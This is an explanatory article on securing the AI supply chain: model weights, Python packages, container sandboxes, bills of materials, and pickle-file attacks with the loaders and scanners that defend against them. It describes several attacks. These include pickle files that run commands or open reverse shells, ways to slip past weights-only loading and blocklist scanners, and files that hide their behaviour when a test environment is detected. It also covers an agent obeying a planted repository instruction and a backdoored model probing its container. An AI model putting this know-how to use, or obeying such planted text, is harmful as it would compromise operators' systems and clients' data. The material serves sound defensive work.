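# Supply-chain integrity for AI systems: checking model weights, Python packages and sandboxes

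## What a trust root is and why AI systems have three weak ones

Supply-chain integrity means that a system's components are the ones its operator meant to install, come from the people the operator believes made them, and were not altered on the way. The problem is much older than AI, and most of the tools for it come from ordinary software. It is awkward for AI systems because their operators assemble them largely from other people's work. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists trained weights, fine-tuning adapters, datasets, packages and container images among the parts that automated pipelines now fetch from third parties.

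Suppose a company wants an assistant for its analysts. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the model weights. These are the numbers learned in training, stored in files, that determine what the model does. The company installs Python packages that load the weights and use them to answer requests. It then builds an agent, a program that lets the model act through tools in a loop. The agent writes and runs short scripts to analyse clients' spreadsheets. Nobody reads the scripts beforehand, so they run in a container, a group of processes that the operating system confines to its own set of files and, if the operator configures it, to a short list of network addresses. The container is the company's sandbox, the general name for software that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The company promises its clients that no script can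 read another client's files or send data outside, but this promise depends on software mostly written by others.

### A checker and the program that runs it

A trust root is a component whose correctness other security checks depend on and which nothing else in the system checks. Suppose a company scans every file it downloads, and someone replaces the scanner with a program that reports every file as "clean". All later results are worthless, and the company can't tell this from the results. A second scanner could check the first, but then nothing would check the second. The chain of checks has to end somewhere, and the last component in it is the trust root.

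Something close to this happened in March 2026 to Trivy, an open-source security scanner that software projects run automatically on their builds. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, an attacker with compromised credentials published a malicious Trivy release on 19 March. The attacker also repointed 76 of the 77 version tags of the add-on that GitHub projects use to run the scanner (early notices counted 75 of 76). The replacement code stole secrets from the build machines and then, according to the security firm Snyk, ran the ordinary scan, so the builds looked normal. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland note that security software is itself part of what a system has to trust.

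Standards bodies use the related term "root of trust" more strictly. *Roots of Trust* (2016), from the US standards institute NIST, reserves it for highly reliable hardware, firmware and software that perform specific security functions. Because other parts of the system inherently trust these components, they must be secure by design, and they are often built into hardware that malware cannot alter. An ISO definition, reproduced in the *root of trust* entry of the Estonian security dictionary AKIT, is closer to the sense above: a component that must always behave as expected because its misbehaviour cannot be detected. In that sense, a component can be a trust root because of its position in the system, even if nobody designed it for the job. A file of weights from a public website can therefore be a trust root just as a security chip can, though a weak one.

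The trusted computing base is the wider set of all the components whose failure or compromise would break a system's security claims. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, contrast this set, which they want to keep small, with the much larger amount of software and hardware that can misbehave without affecting security. A component outside the set may still fail in a way that denies somebody access, but it must never cause the system to grant access wrongly. For example, if the website with the weights goes offline, the company has no model that day, but its promise to clients still holds.

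Whether model weights belong in the trusted computing base depends mostly on what the company promises. NIST's glossary entry, *trusted computing base (TCB)*, covers the protection mechanisms that enforce a security policy, and a file of weights protects nothing. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, nevertheless includes the core weights, along with the sandbox and the storage for secrets. If the company promises only that scripts stay inside the container, and the container can withstand any attack, even malicious weights can be left out of the trusted computing base, but they belong in it if the company also promises that the analyses are honest.

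### How the three parts reach the machine

Developers usually distribute weights through a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face or Kaggle that stores models for others to download. Google, explaining its work on model signing, describes at least three stages, usually handled by different teams and perhaps sometimes by different companies: one team trains a large model, another fine-tunes it for a task, and a third builds it into an application. Each handover goes through a hub or an internal store. Anyone with the developer's upload credentials could change the file, as could anyone who fine-tunes or converts the model and uploads the result, the hub's operator, an intruder at any of these, or someone with access to the company's own storage. They could adjust the weights slightly, plant a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger), or leave the model's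 behaviour unchanged and hide malicious code in the file that runs when the company loads it.

Python packages nearly always come from the Python Package Index (PyPI). A package's maintainers build it into files and upload them, and the installer downloads those files along with any other packages they depend on. The uploaded files do not have to match the source code that people read on GitHub. Anyone who holds a maintainer's upload token can publish a release. PyPI (2026) traced malicious March releases of two packages, one of them the widely used AI library LiteLLM, to an API token that leaked through the compromised security scanner Trivy.

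The sandbox has two parts, which come from different sources. The operating system's software repository supplies the kernel and the program that starts containers, and the distribution's maintainers can change both. The container image, which holds the files that a process inside will see, comes from a container registry such as Docker Hub. The image's publisher, the makers of any base image underneath it and the registry's operator can all affect its contents. As with package indexes, what a registry distributes may not match the project's source code. Aqua Security, the firm behind Trivy, reported that malicious images with the version numbers 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 appeared on Docker Hub on 22 March. A notice on an Openwall (2026) mailing list pointed out that neither version had a matching release or tag on GitHub, so reading the source project carefully would not have revealed the problem.

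Image names are also a risk because a tag such as "latest" points to whatever the publisher, or someone with the publisher's access, pushed most recently. In October 2026, LiteLLM's "latest" tag pointed to a malicious image for about two and a half hours, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

### Digests, signatures, attestations and logs

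Referring to a file by its contents avoids the problem of movable labels. A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual function, always produces 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is one word or a hundred gigabytes of weights. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello", which differs in a single byte, begins 185f8db3, and the remaining characters are just as unrelated. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so if the digest of the company's copy matches the expected value, the company has the expected file, byte for byte.

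In the Trivy attack, projects that called the add-on by version tag received the malicious code, while those that specified a full commit hash kept the code they had chosen. A commit hash is the fingerprint that the version-control system Git computes for one exact state of the source. OSV's entry advises everyone to use full commit hashes.

A digest check is only as trustworthy as the source of the expected value. If the company copies that value from the page that offers the file, an intruder who can replace the file can also compute a new digest in seconds and replace the old one. A signature protects against this because it is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or identity approved a given digest. Traditionally, the publisher signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives everyone the matching public key to check the signatures. The intruder can still alter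 the file and compute its new digest, but cannot produce the publisher's signature over that digest without the private key.

Lampson and colleagues concluded in 1992 that a recipient can fetch a signed message from an untrusted place and still be as confident about who sent it, so the storage and the network do not need to be part of the trusted computing base. The company can therefore check that a file is intact without trusting the hub or any mirror. It must instead trust the private key's keeper, the program that verifies the signature, and the route by which it learned the right public key. To protect that route, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) recommends that users fetch the project's public key from a fixed commit, because a copy fetched by release tag is only as safe as the rules that stop people from moving the tag.

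Neither tool records a file's history. A provenance attestation does, in a signed statement of how, where and from what source the file was built. It identifies the file by digest, so nobody can move it to a different file without detection. For a trained model, Tan and colleagues propose that it record the datasets with their versions and digests, the training scripts, the software environment, the main training settings, the type of accelerator and the digests of the output files. Their short position paper has a design and an evaluation plan but no results yet. An attestation is still a claim by whoever signed it, and an intruder who controls the build system can make that system sign a false one.

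A transparency log is a public, append-only record of signatures or releases that lets outsiders notice unexpected entries. Sigstore, a set of signing tools that Google recommends for models, writes signatures to such a log. Without a log, a thief who steals a publisher's signing credentials can sign a bad file and give it to one victim without leaving a public trace. If the victim's software accepts only signatures that appear in the log, the thief has to leave an entry that the publisher can see. The thief could still log signatures for two different files, and both would verify, so Google's claim that logging rules out "split-view attacks", in which different users receive different models under one name, seems too strong. Someone has to monitor the log to notice the extra entry.

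### Four questions

The company can now ask four things about any file it is about to use:

1. Is the file unchanged?
2. Who published it?
3. How was it made?
4. Does it behave well?

A digest shows whether a file has changed, a signature shows who published it, and an attestation provides evidence about how it was made. No comparable tool shows whether the file behaves well, because testing, scanning and reading it are all incomplete checks. Establishing one of these properties never establishes the next, though people tend to treat it as if it does.

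A perfectly copied file can still be an impostor's upload under a look-alike name. A file can also carry a genuine signature even though the publisher built it on an infected machine, because the signature covers only the file's digest, not how the file was made. Even an accurate record of how a file was made does not guarantee how it will behave. A developer may train on poisoned data and faithfully record the digest of every poisoned file, and a compiler can insert a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean, as Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The worry is also practical, since LiteLLM (2026) admits that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release of October 2026.

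Google's case for signing also depends on an assumption. Google writes that signing a model during training and checking the signature before every use guarantees that users can trust the model, provided the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. That assumption covers most of the third question, and the fourth needs a further assumption about the training data and the people who chose it. Signing is still well worth doing because users then need to worry only about the people who made the file, rather than everyone who touched it.

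Missing evidence doesn't prove that a file is malicious, since many harmless files are unsigned. Tan and colleagues propose a gate at the entrance to a company's systems that allows, quarantines or blocks each file. If there is too little evidence to decide, the gate quarantines the file until a person has looked at it.

### What is particular to AI

Checking how ordinary software behaves is laborious, but an engineer can at least read the source code. Model weights can't be read this way. Google calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights", and a small change among billions of numbers leaves no line that a reviewer could point to. The remaining option is to run the model and watch what it does, but a backdoor stays hidden on inputs without its trigger. Tan and colleagues concede that static analysis, which examines a file without running it, cannot fully detect subtle backdoors,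 and that integrity checks cannot rule them out.

The packages are weak because of the access they need. An AI application typically calls several model providers, a cloud account and a database, and the package that connects them needs credentials for all of them. LiteLLM, for example, routes requests to many providers through one interface. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs who thought the attackers had deliberately picked LiteLLM, along with security scanners, because such tools run where valuable secrets are likely to be. One bad package in this position harms the company far more than the package's function would suggest.

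The sandbox is also a weak trust root. A container ordinarily confines a program that somebody wrote for a known purpose, and the main worry is a bug. The company's container runs a new, model-written program for every task. Dehghantanha therefore treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" and advises operators to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. In his example, an agent clones a software project whose description tells AI systems to download and run a file, and the agent does so. This attack can work even if the model has no bad intent and no backdoor. A better model also writes better code for attackers as well as for the company, so the fact that a sandbox contained last year's model is only modest evidence that it will contain this year's.

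These weaknesses also compound. A backdoored model can write a script that probes the container from inside, and if the script escapes, the credentials that the packages hold are the obvious target.

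## Listing the components a system trusts

The company can only ask those four questions about components it knows about. Developers listing components from memory usually name the model and the packages they chose, which leaves out most of what the system trusts. They can build a better inventory by starting from the running machine and tracing each part back to its supplier.

### Walking through the example system

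A downloaded model usually consists of several files. Hugging Face keeps them in a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, the repository can hold weights in several formats, configuration files, tokenizers, prompt templates and Python code. The tokenizer splits text into numbered pieces that the model can process. The configuration describes the network and can also name Python code for the loader to run. The chat template arranges a conversation into the single text that the model reads. Someone who edits the template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights, so the inventory should include these small files too.

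The repository's name may not identify the weights. The guide's example is a repository for the model Qwen3-8B that offers several quantizations, which are copies of the weights with the numbers rounded to save memory, each in a separate file. The inventory should record which file the company loads, who converted it and which model it derives from. In *Same same but also different*, Google's guidance for security teams, Chuvakin (2025) suggests asking where an artifact came from, who authored, changed or trained it, which datasets went into it and which source code produced it. For a typical downloaded model, the company knows where it got the file but has to rely on the publisher's claims for the rest.

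The loader is the code that turns these files into a working model. Most of it comes in Python packages, though some model repositories include extra loader code. Besides the packages the developers chose, the installer adds transitive dependencies, which are packages that other packages need. For example, the standard Linux installation of PyTorch, the library most open-weight models run on, adds more than a dozen NVIDIA packages. The Python interpreter runs all of this code.

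The operating system's kernel and the GPU driver are below the interpreter, and part of the driver runs inside the kernel. A container can't normally use the GPU, so a company that runs its model in one also installs NVIDIA's container toolkit, which uses administrator rights to give the container access. The sandbox for the model's scripts depends on the same kernel, the program that starts containers, the network rules and a base image.

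Build tools and scanners are the easiest components to leave off the list because they handle each release before it is deployed but never run in the finished system.

After a first pass, the company's inventory might look like this, with the components that could do the most damage at the top:

| Component | Source | Version or digest | Privileges held | Evidence of integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
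| Build service and scanner | GitHub; scanner's vendor | Full commit hash for the scanner only | Credentials that publish the company's releases | Commit hash matches; nobody has read the code |
| Kernel and GPU driver | Linux distribution; NVIDIA | Package versions | Everything on the machine | Suppliers' signatures |
| Container runtime and GPU container toolkit | Linux distribution; NVIDIA | Package versions | Administrator rights on the machine | Suppliers' signatures |
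| Application image with the Python interpreter | Docker Hub | Image digest | Everything the agent holds | Digest matches; no record of the build |
| Direct packages, including the loader | PyPI | Exact versions and digests | API keys, cloud account, database | Digests match; build records for some |
| Transitive packages | PyPI | Exact versions, no digests yet | Same as the direct packages | None yet |
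| Loader code from the model's repository | Hugging Face | Full commit hash | Same as the direct packages | One developer has read it |
| Weights | Hugging Face | Full commit hash; SHA-256 of each file | Whatever the agent's tools can reach | Digests from the first download; no signature |
| Base model behind the weights | Another publisher on Hugging Face | Name only | Acts through the weights | Publisher's statement |
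| Tokenizer, configuration, chat template | Hugging Face | Full commit hash; SHA-256 of each file | Control over what the model reads; can call up loader code | Digests from the first download |
| Sandbox base image | Docker Hub | Tag "latest" | One client's spreadsheet at a time | None |

The weights have both a commit hash and digests. The commit hash fixes which version the company requests from the hub. The hub could still send something else, so the company also computes the digest of each file it receives. Those digests will reveal any later change, but not one made before the first download.

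### Ranking by reach

The company ranks the entries by what each one could read, send or change if it were malicious. Entries that can change other entries go at the top.

All the Python packages in one process share its privileges, so a small package that colours terminal text can read the same API keys as the package that uses them. The company can therefore rank a handful of processes instead of several hundred packages. It can lower a package's rank only by moving the package to a process with fewer credentials.

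A build-time scanner can rank above the application it scans. The application holds its own API keys and database password, but a scanner that runs in the same job that publishes releases can read the publishing credentials. Whoever controls the scanner can then alter every future version of the application on every machine that installs it. The Trivy attack spread to LiteLLM through such a credential. The rank depends more on the job than on the tool, so the same scanner ranks much lower in a job that has no publishing credentials or other secrets and cannot change the files that go into the release.

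Weights are harder to rank because their access is indirect. The agent acts on what the model writes, so malicious weights can reach whatever the agent's tools can reach. Giving the agent a new tool therefore raises the rank of the weights, even if the file hasn't changed.

A component's reach doesn't show how likely it is to be compromised. The kernel could do almost anything, but its supplier signs it and many people examine it. The company should start with the entries that have long reach and poor evidence, which in this table are the scanner and the transitive packages.

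### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is an inventory that programs can read. Software suppliers already exchange such lists, and two of the standard formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation.

CycloneDX has supported machine-learning models since version 1.5. It lists a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model", with a name, a version, a manufacturer, a supplier and a package URL, a standard identifier that can include the commit hash. The guide's example for an older Qwen model is `pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen-7B@ef3c5c9c57b252f3149c1408daf4d649ec8b6c85`. A "model card" section can record the datasets, test results, intended uses, known limitations and energy use, and other fields cover the model's pedigree and tokenizer. The current version, 1.7, became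 a formal standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* scheduled the next version for autumn 2026 and Ecma's approval for that December.

SPDX 3 divides its fields into profiles, including one for AI and one for datasets. A sample record from the SPDX AI Working Group covers training settings, performance metrics and energy use. Version 3.0.1 of SPDX's *AI* profile also requires each AI package to have exactly one entry for the licence that the list's author concluded applies. SPDX (2026) published a first release candidate of version 3.1 in January and warned that features might still change. In the slides *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026) mentions updates to both profiles and plans for a second candidate. SPDX had not announced a final version on its *News & Announcements* page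 by mid-October.

Programs write most of these lists. OWASP's generator takes a model's name on Hugging Face, collects the repository's own metadata and formats it as a CycloneDX file. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) describes a generator for SPDX 3.0 that works on top of MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects. The generator combines fixed rules with a language model. In July, the paper called such tools scarce. Pitloom, which SPDX announced in October, reads Python build settings and the model files themselves.

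*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners have issued voluntary guidance on what a list of an AI system's components should contain.

### How complete the lists are, and what they prove

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran OWASP's bill of materials generator on 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. They used the generator's own score out of 100, which adds points for five groups of fields and deducts some for important gaps. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. Only 39.35% of the bills of materials named a dataset, 16.74% gave technical limitations, and none stated an intended use.

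The scores are somewhat inflated because every list earned 20 points for required fields, such as the format's name and a serial number, that don't describe the model. Nearly every list also had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained more than placeholder text. The zero for intended use is probably unfair to publishers, because model cards often describe it. The field is empty in all 97,940 lists, which suggests that the generator doesn't extract it. The study therefore can't fully separate what publishers documented from what the generator could extract.

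More important for security, the fields that Erfan and colleagues counted do not include a digest of the weights file, so a list could have all of them and still give the company nothing to compare its copy with.

Even a list with digests verifies nothing by itself, because it is only a statement by whoever wrote it and can be wrong. In an example in the CycloneDX guide, a model's package URL contains a commit hash that begins 4c46cd0, but a short label supposedly derived from that URL contains the hash 244fd47. The error is harmless because the label is used only for cross-references inside the list, but a program that checks the format would not detect it.

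The general problem, according to Tan and colleagues, is that publishers rarely bind their claims cryptographically to the files those claims describe. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes including these bindings in the list. A publisher could then commit to a particular training dataset without sharing it. The company would still have to recompute the digests of its own files, compare them with those in the list, and check who signed it.

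An unverified list is still useful for searching. When somebody reports a bad package or model, the company can find out in minutes whether it uses that component.

### How flagged models spread

Many projects apparently never make that search. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security firm Protect AI had flagged by January 2026, for instance because loading them could run hidden code. They searched public code on GitHub for each model's exact name and noted which matching projects also published packages. On Hugging Face, they used the tags that declare a fine-tuned model's base model, and they searched the code of Spaces, the web applications the site hosts.

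| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 derived models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Some of this is harmless. The most-referenced model, with 976 references, is one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The second is a real sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads, which the study calls lxyuan/distilbert-student. Protect AI flagged it because its weights are in a pickle file, a format that can run code when a program loads it. Nguyen and colleagues found 594 references to it in 449 repositories, as well as 82 Spaces and 24 fine-tuned models. Only four of those 24 had moved to a safer format, and most had no scan result of their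 own. The company's inventory has a row for the base model because a warning about that model may never appear on the page of a model made from it.

The researchers then took 1,156 Python files from 817 of the repositories, leaving out tests, and traced each flagged name to the call that downloads or loads the model. No recurring pattern included a check of the model file's hash or origin. But the method looks for frequent patterns, so it could miss the rare project that does check.

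These figures measure exposure, not actual attacks. A program may name a model without ever loading it, and the scanner's labels can be wrong. The search also missed all private code and any names that a program assembles as it runs, so the true number of references is probably higher.

### How an inventory goes wrong

An inventory built from the developers' list of requirements will miss the transitive packages. Reading the installed environment finds them, but it can miss compiled libraries that some packages carry inside their own files, because the installer doesn't list those libraries separately. For example, NumPy, the standard package for numerical work, usually includes a copy of the mathematical library OpenBLAS. Neither method finds the tools that suppliers use themselves. A company that used LiteLLM but had never installed the Trivy scanner would have had no entry for it, even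 though it led to the malicious release.

Other code is downloaded only when the program runs. Transformers, Hugging Face's model-loading package, has an option called `trust_remote_code` that lets it download and run Python code from a model's repository. Nguyen and colleagues counted 48 places where developers had switched this option on while loading a flagged model. If the model's configuration file points to code in a different repository, pinning the model to a specific commit doesn't stop that code from changing. The company can leave the option off. If a model needs its own code, the company can save a copy, read it, and load the model from local files with the network blocked.

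Movable tags, such as "latest" on the sandbox image in the table, make an accurate inventory go out of date even when nobody at the company changes anything. This also happens with models, because a Hugging Face download that doesn't specify a version gets the newest one on the repository's main branch. The company can prevent this by recording the digest or full commit hash behind each name in the inventory and making its deployment scripts request exactly that version. Updates then happen only when someone edits the entry, so the company has to schedule them to avoid running old versions with known flaws.

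## Opening a model file without running its code

A full commit hash identifies the weights file the company has requested but doesn't show whether the file is safe to load. Pickle files, such as the sentiment classifier that Protect AI flagged, can run an attacker's program as they load.

### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for building the objects, whereas many formats only describe an object and leave the loading program to build it. During deserialization, which turns the saved bytes back into objects in memory, a small interpreter inside Python called the pickle machine carries out these instructions one by one. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, from which it takes the most recent item first.

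Most instructions just put a number or a piece of text on the stack, or collect such items into a list. But a saved model can also contain objects of a type that some Python package defines, and rebuilding those takes code from that package. The format therefore has instructions that import a function by name and call it. A harmless file can show both:

| Instruction | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards (top item last) |
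|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL builtins print` | Imports Python's `print` function | `print` |
| `BINUNICODE "hello"` | Adds a piece of text | `print`, `"hello"` |
| `TUPLE1` | Wraps the text as a set of arguments | `print`, `("hello",)` |
| `REDUCE` | Removes both items, calls the function with the arguments, adds the result | `None` |
| `STOP` | Hands the top item to the program that opened the file | empty |

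The fourth instruction prints "hello" on the screen, although the program that opened the file contains no call to `print`. Instead of a model, the program gets `None`, Python's value for "nothing". An attacker would replace `print` with a function that runs operating-system commands. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found such files on Hugging Face. Some stole credentials, and others opened a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can run commands on the victim's machine.

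The attacker's command can access everything the loading process can, including the company's API keys and database. It runs before the loading call returns, so inspecting the loaded object cannot prevent the attack.

Harmless model files also contain instructions to import and call functions. PyTorch's standard save function writes a pickle file, usually inside a ZIP archive. When loaded, the pickle file imports a PyTorch function for rebuilding tensors (arrays of numbers) and calls it for each tensor in the model. An import followed by a call is therefore weak evidence of an attack. A defence has to check which function the file calls, and sometimes how the file uses it.

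### How common pickle still is

In the newest count, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories. The repositories were all created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month.

Kellas and colleagues had put the share at about 44.9% in March 2025. Pickle's actual decline is probably smaller than the gap between the two figures, because their count covered all repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, however old, while the newer count includes only those published since July 2025. Publishers of new models have largely moved to other formats, but many people still download older models. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle.

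Pickle files also appear alongside weights stored in safer formats. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file holding the training settings. The model runs without that file, so the company can skip downloading it.

### Formats that hold only data

The strongest protection is a format with no instructions for importing or calling anything. The usual choice is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. A safetensors file has three parts:

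1. Eight bytes give the length of the header as a whole number.
2. The header, written as JSON text, lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions in the data.
3. The remaining bytes are the numbers themselves.

For a file with a single tensor of four 16-bit numbers, the header could be:

`{"bias":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}`

This header has 57 characters, which the safetensors library pads with spaces to 64. The header's length is stored in eight bytes and the numbers take up another eight, so the file has 8 + 64 + 8 = 80 bytes. To load it, a program reads the length, parses the header, checks that the numbers' positions fit the stated shape and the file size, and copies the numbers into memory. The header can also hold free text, such as a note on the file's origin, but the loader doesn't execute it.

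Safetensors rules out the pickle attack because its files can't name a function. A malformed file could still do damage through a bug in the loader, but the loader does little, and Kellas and colleagues point to independent security audits of the format. Using Safetensors also doesn't establish whether the weights contain a backdoor or whether an impostor uploaded them. GGUF, a common format for quantized models, holds more kinds of information, but the same researchers knew of no dangerous operations in it.

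A model file can still run code when its format has a reputation for safety. The machine-learning library Keras has a format that stores the model's design along with its weights, and the loader creates whatever components are listed in the file. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes CVE-2025-1550, a flaw from early 2025 that allowed code to run through this step, even with the library's "safe mode" on. Safetensors avoids the problem by leaving out the design, which then has to come from code somewhere else.

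Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in the repository for older software, and a loader that can't find the new file may load the old one instead. In Transformers, the setting `use_safetensors=True` prevents this.

### Restricted loaders

If a model comes only as pickle, the company can open it with a restricted loader, a version of the pickle machine that imports only functions on an approved list. PyTorch's version, weights-only mode, mainly allows functions that rebuild tensors and simple containers. It would stop the example above at the first instruction because `print` isn't on the list.

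PyTorch has had this mode since 2022, but users had to switch it on until version 2.6 made it the default. That version came out on 29 January 2025, according to the newsletter *Weekly Project News*. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the developers' notice of the new default, calls ordinary pickle loading "inherently unsafe". Older versions still run any code in the file unless the user asks for the restriction, and newer versions do the same if the calling code sets `weights_only=False`.

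PyTorch's weights-only restriction has failed seriously once. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records that in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands even with it on. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. The original advisory, OSV's *PyTorch*, points out that PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe, so the flaw exposed people who had followed the advice. Digregorio and colleagues, who reproduced the flaw, report that the attack starts when the model first processes an input, so a file that loads without trouble may still be malicious.

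The approved list also blocks harmless models. Kellas and colleagues analysed 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that weights-only mode would reject. Developers often respond by turning the protection off. The makers of flair, a text-processing library, did this in its loading code, so flair's users lost the protection without choosing to. The company can search its installed packages for `weights_only=False` to find such cases.

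PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses each library's source code to list the classes and functions that a genuine model from that library could need. If a file refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and stops only if something tries to use it.

The researchers tested PickleBall and weights-only mode on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing. Both blocked all 84 malicious models. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), and weights-only mode loaded 157 (62.3%). The researchers counted a model as loaded only if it gave the same output as it did after ordinary pickle loading.

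The results depend heavily on the library. Weights-only mode loaded none of the 95 models from flair, the speech library PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO, but it loaded every model from the other twelve libraries. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95. For a language model like the company's, weights-only mode will usually be enough. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested the mode on 3,000 popular text-generation models, and it rejected only 54 (1.8%).

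The same July 2026 study also found a way past weights-only mode. The mode checks a function's name, so it fails if the victim has already installed a package that replaces the code behind an approved name. With such a package installed, the mode stopped only 39 of 1,000 malicious files. This is more a problem with packages than with the loader, since an attacker who can get a malicious package onto the machine can usually run code without a model file.

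### Scanners

A scanner checks a model file for suspicious content. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. The simplest kind lists the functions a pickle file would import, without calling them, and compares their names with a blocklist of dangerous functions or an allowlist of harmless ones.

A blocklist covers only what its authors have thought of. Python and its packages contain many functions that can run code or load another file, and anyone can publish more. A scanner may also look for the pickle data in a different part of the file from the one PyTorch will load. In some attacks, early instructions change the effect of later ones, which a list of names doesn't capture. Updates help only after somebody has reported an attack. Digregorio and colleagues note that weeks after the Keras flaw became public, some of Hugging Face's scanners still missed files that exploited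 it.

Pradhan and colleagues devised three methods of hiding an attack, applied each to 1,000 harmless models and ran five tools on the resulting 3,000 files. ModelScan and PickleScan, two widely used scanners that rely on blocklists, caught none of them, although each had caught 84 of 85 malicious files from an earlier collection. The 3,000 files have little variety, because each method used only 20 different payloads. The test therefore shows what a determined attacker can do, while the earlier result is closer to what the scanners achieve against known attacks.

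Allowlists, by contrast, flag too many harmless files. Fickling, a scanner with a very short list of approved functions, caught all 3,000 malicious files in this test but also flagged 2,834 of the 3,000 harmless ones, so its warnings give the company little help in telling the two apart.

DITTO, which Qin and colleagues presented in October 2026, examines how a file uses a function as well as the function's name. It lets PyTorch or another library find the pickle data as usual, then imitates the pickle machine without making any risky calls. It records what the file would do with each unfamiliar function, and a language model reads the record and gives a verdict. This helps with functions that have both harmless and harmful uses. Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in the researchers' survey "unsafe", but manual inspection found no attack in any of them. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`,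 a general-purpose Python function, to fetch parts of the network.

On 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every attack and raised an average of seven false alarms per run (0.7%). It needed about four seconds per file, while the other scanners took a fraction of a second. Its accuracy depends on the language model it uses. With the small GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default DeepSeek model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 attacks, but with a small Gemini model it made no mistakes. About two-thirds of the test files came from the researchers' own study of where existing scanners fail, which had shaped DITTO's design, so it may do worse on unfamiliar files. An attacker can also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood this in a preliminary test, but that is only weak evidence that it can resist such attacks.

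Another kind of scanner loads the model in an isolated environment and monitors what it does. RE-MOAT, which Digregorio and colleagues described in June 2026, records system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open files, start processes or use the network. Models that run on the same library make mostly the same calls, so the researchers could list those expected during loading and during use. No list has more than 21 entries, and RE-MOAT reports any call that isn't expected.

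The tool detected all 31 demonstration attacks, four of which exploited a flaw that wasn't public at the time. The researchers then ran it on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and they confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious, so there were no false alarms. They didn't inspect the other files, so they couldn't measure how many attacks the tool missed. The test also covered only loading the files, and it left out another 10,815 that needed extra packages.

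In a third test, on 334 files from the PickleBall collection, RE-MOAT's result depends on what counts as malicious. By the original labels, it missed 21 of the 80 malicious files, or 26.2%. The researchers reclassified those 21 as harmless, mostly because they only printed a message, and by the new labels RE-MOAT missed none. The new labels make sense if the goal is to detect files that damage the machine, but the company would probably want to reject any model whose publisher had hidden code in it, even code that only prints a message.

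A malicious file could also hide its harmful behaviour while it is being monitored. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, though its makers knew of no models in circulation that do it. Pradhan and colleagues made three files that check for signs of a test environment. ModelTracer, an older tool that also monitors models as they load, missed two of them.

The table below gives the main results. For restricted loaders, the last column counts harmless models that failed to load, and for scanners it counts false alarms.

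| Test | Tool | How it decides | Malicious files caught | Harmless files rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues: 84 malicious, 252 harmless | PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 100% | 20.2% |
| | Weights-only mode | Fixed allowlist | 100% | 37.7% |
| | ModelScan | Blocklist | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| Pradhan and colleagues: 3,000 malicious, 3,000 harmless | Weights-only mode | Fixed allowlist | 68.0% | 1.8% |
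| | Fickling | Allowlist | 100% | 94.5% |
| | ModelScan | Blocklist | 0% | 0% |
| | PickleScan | Mainly a blocklist | 0% | 0% |
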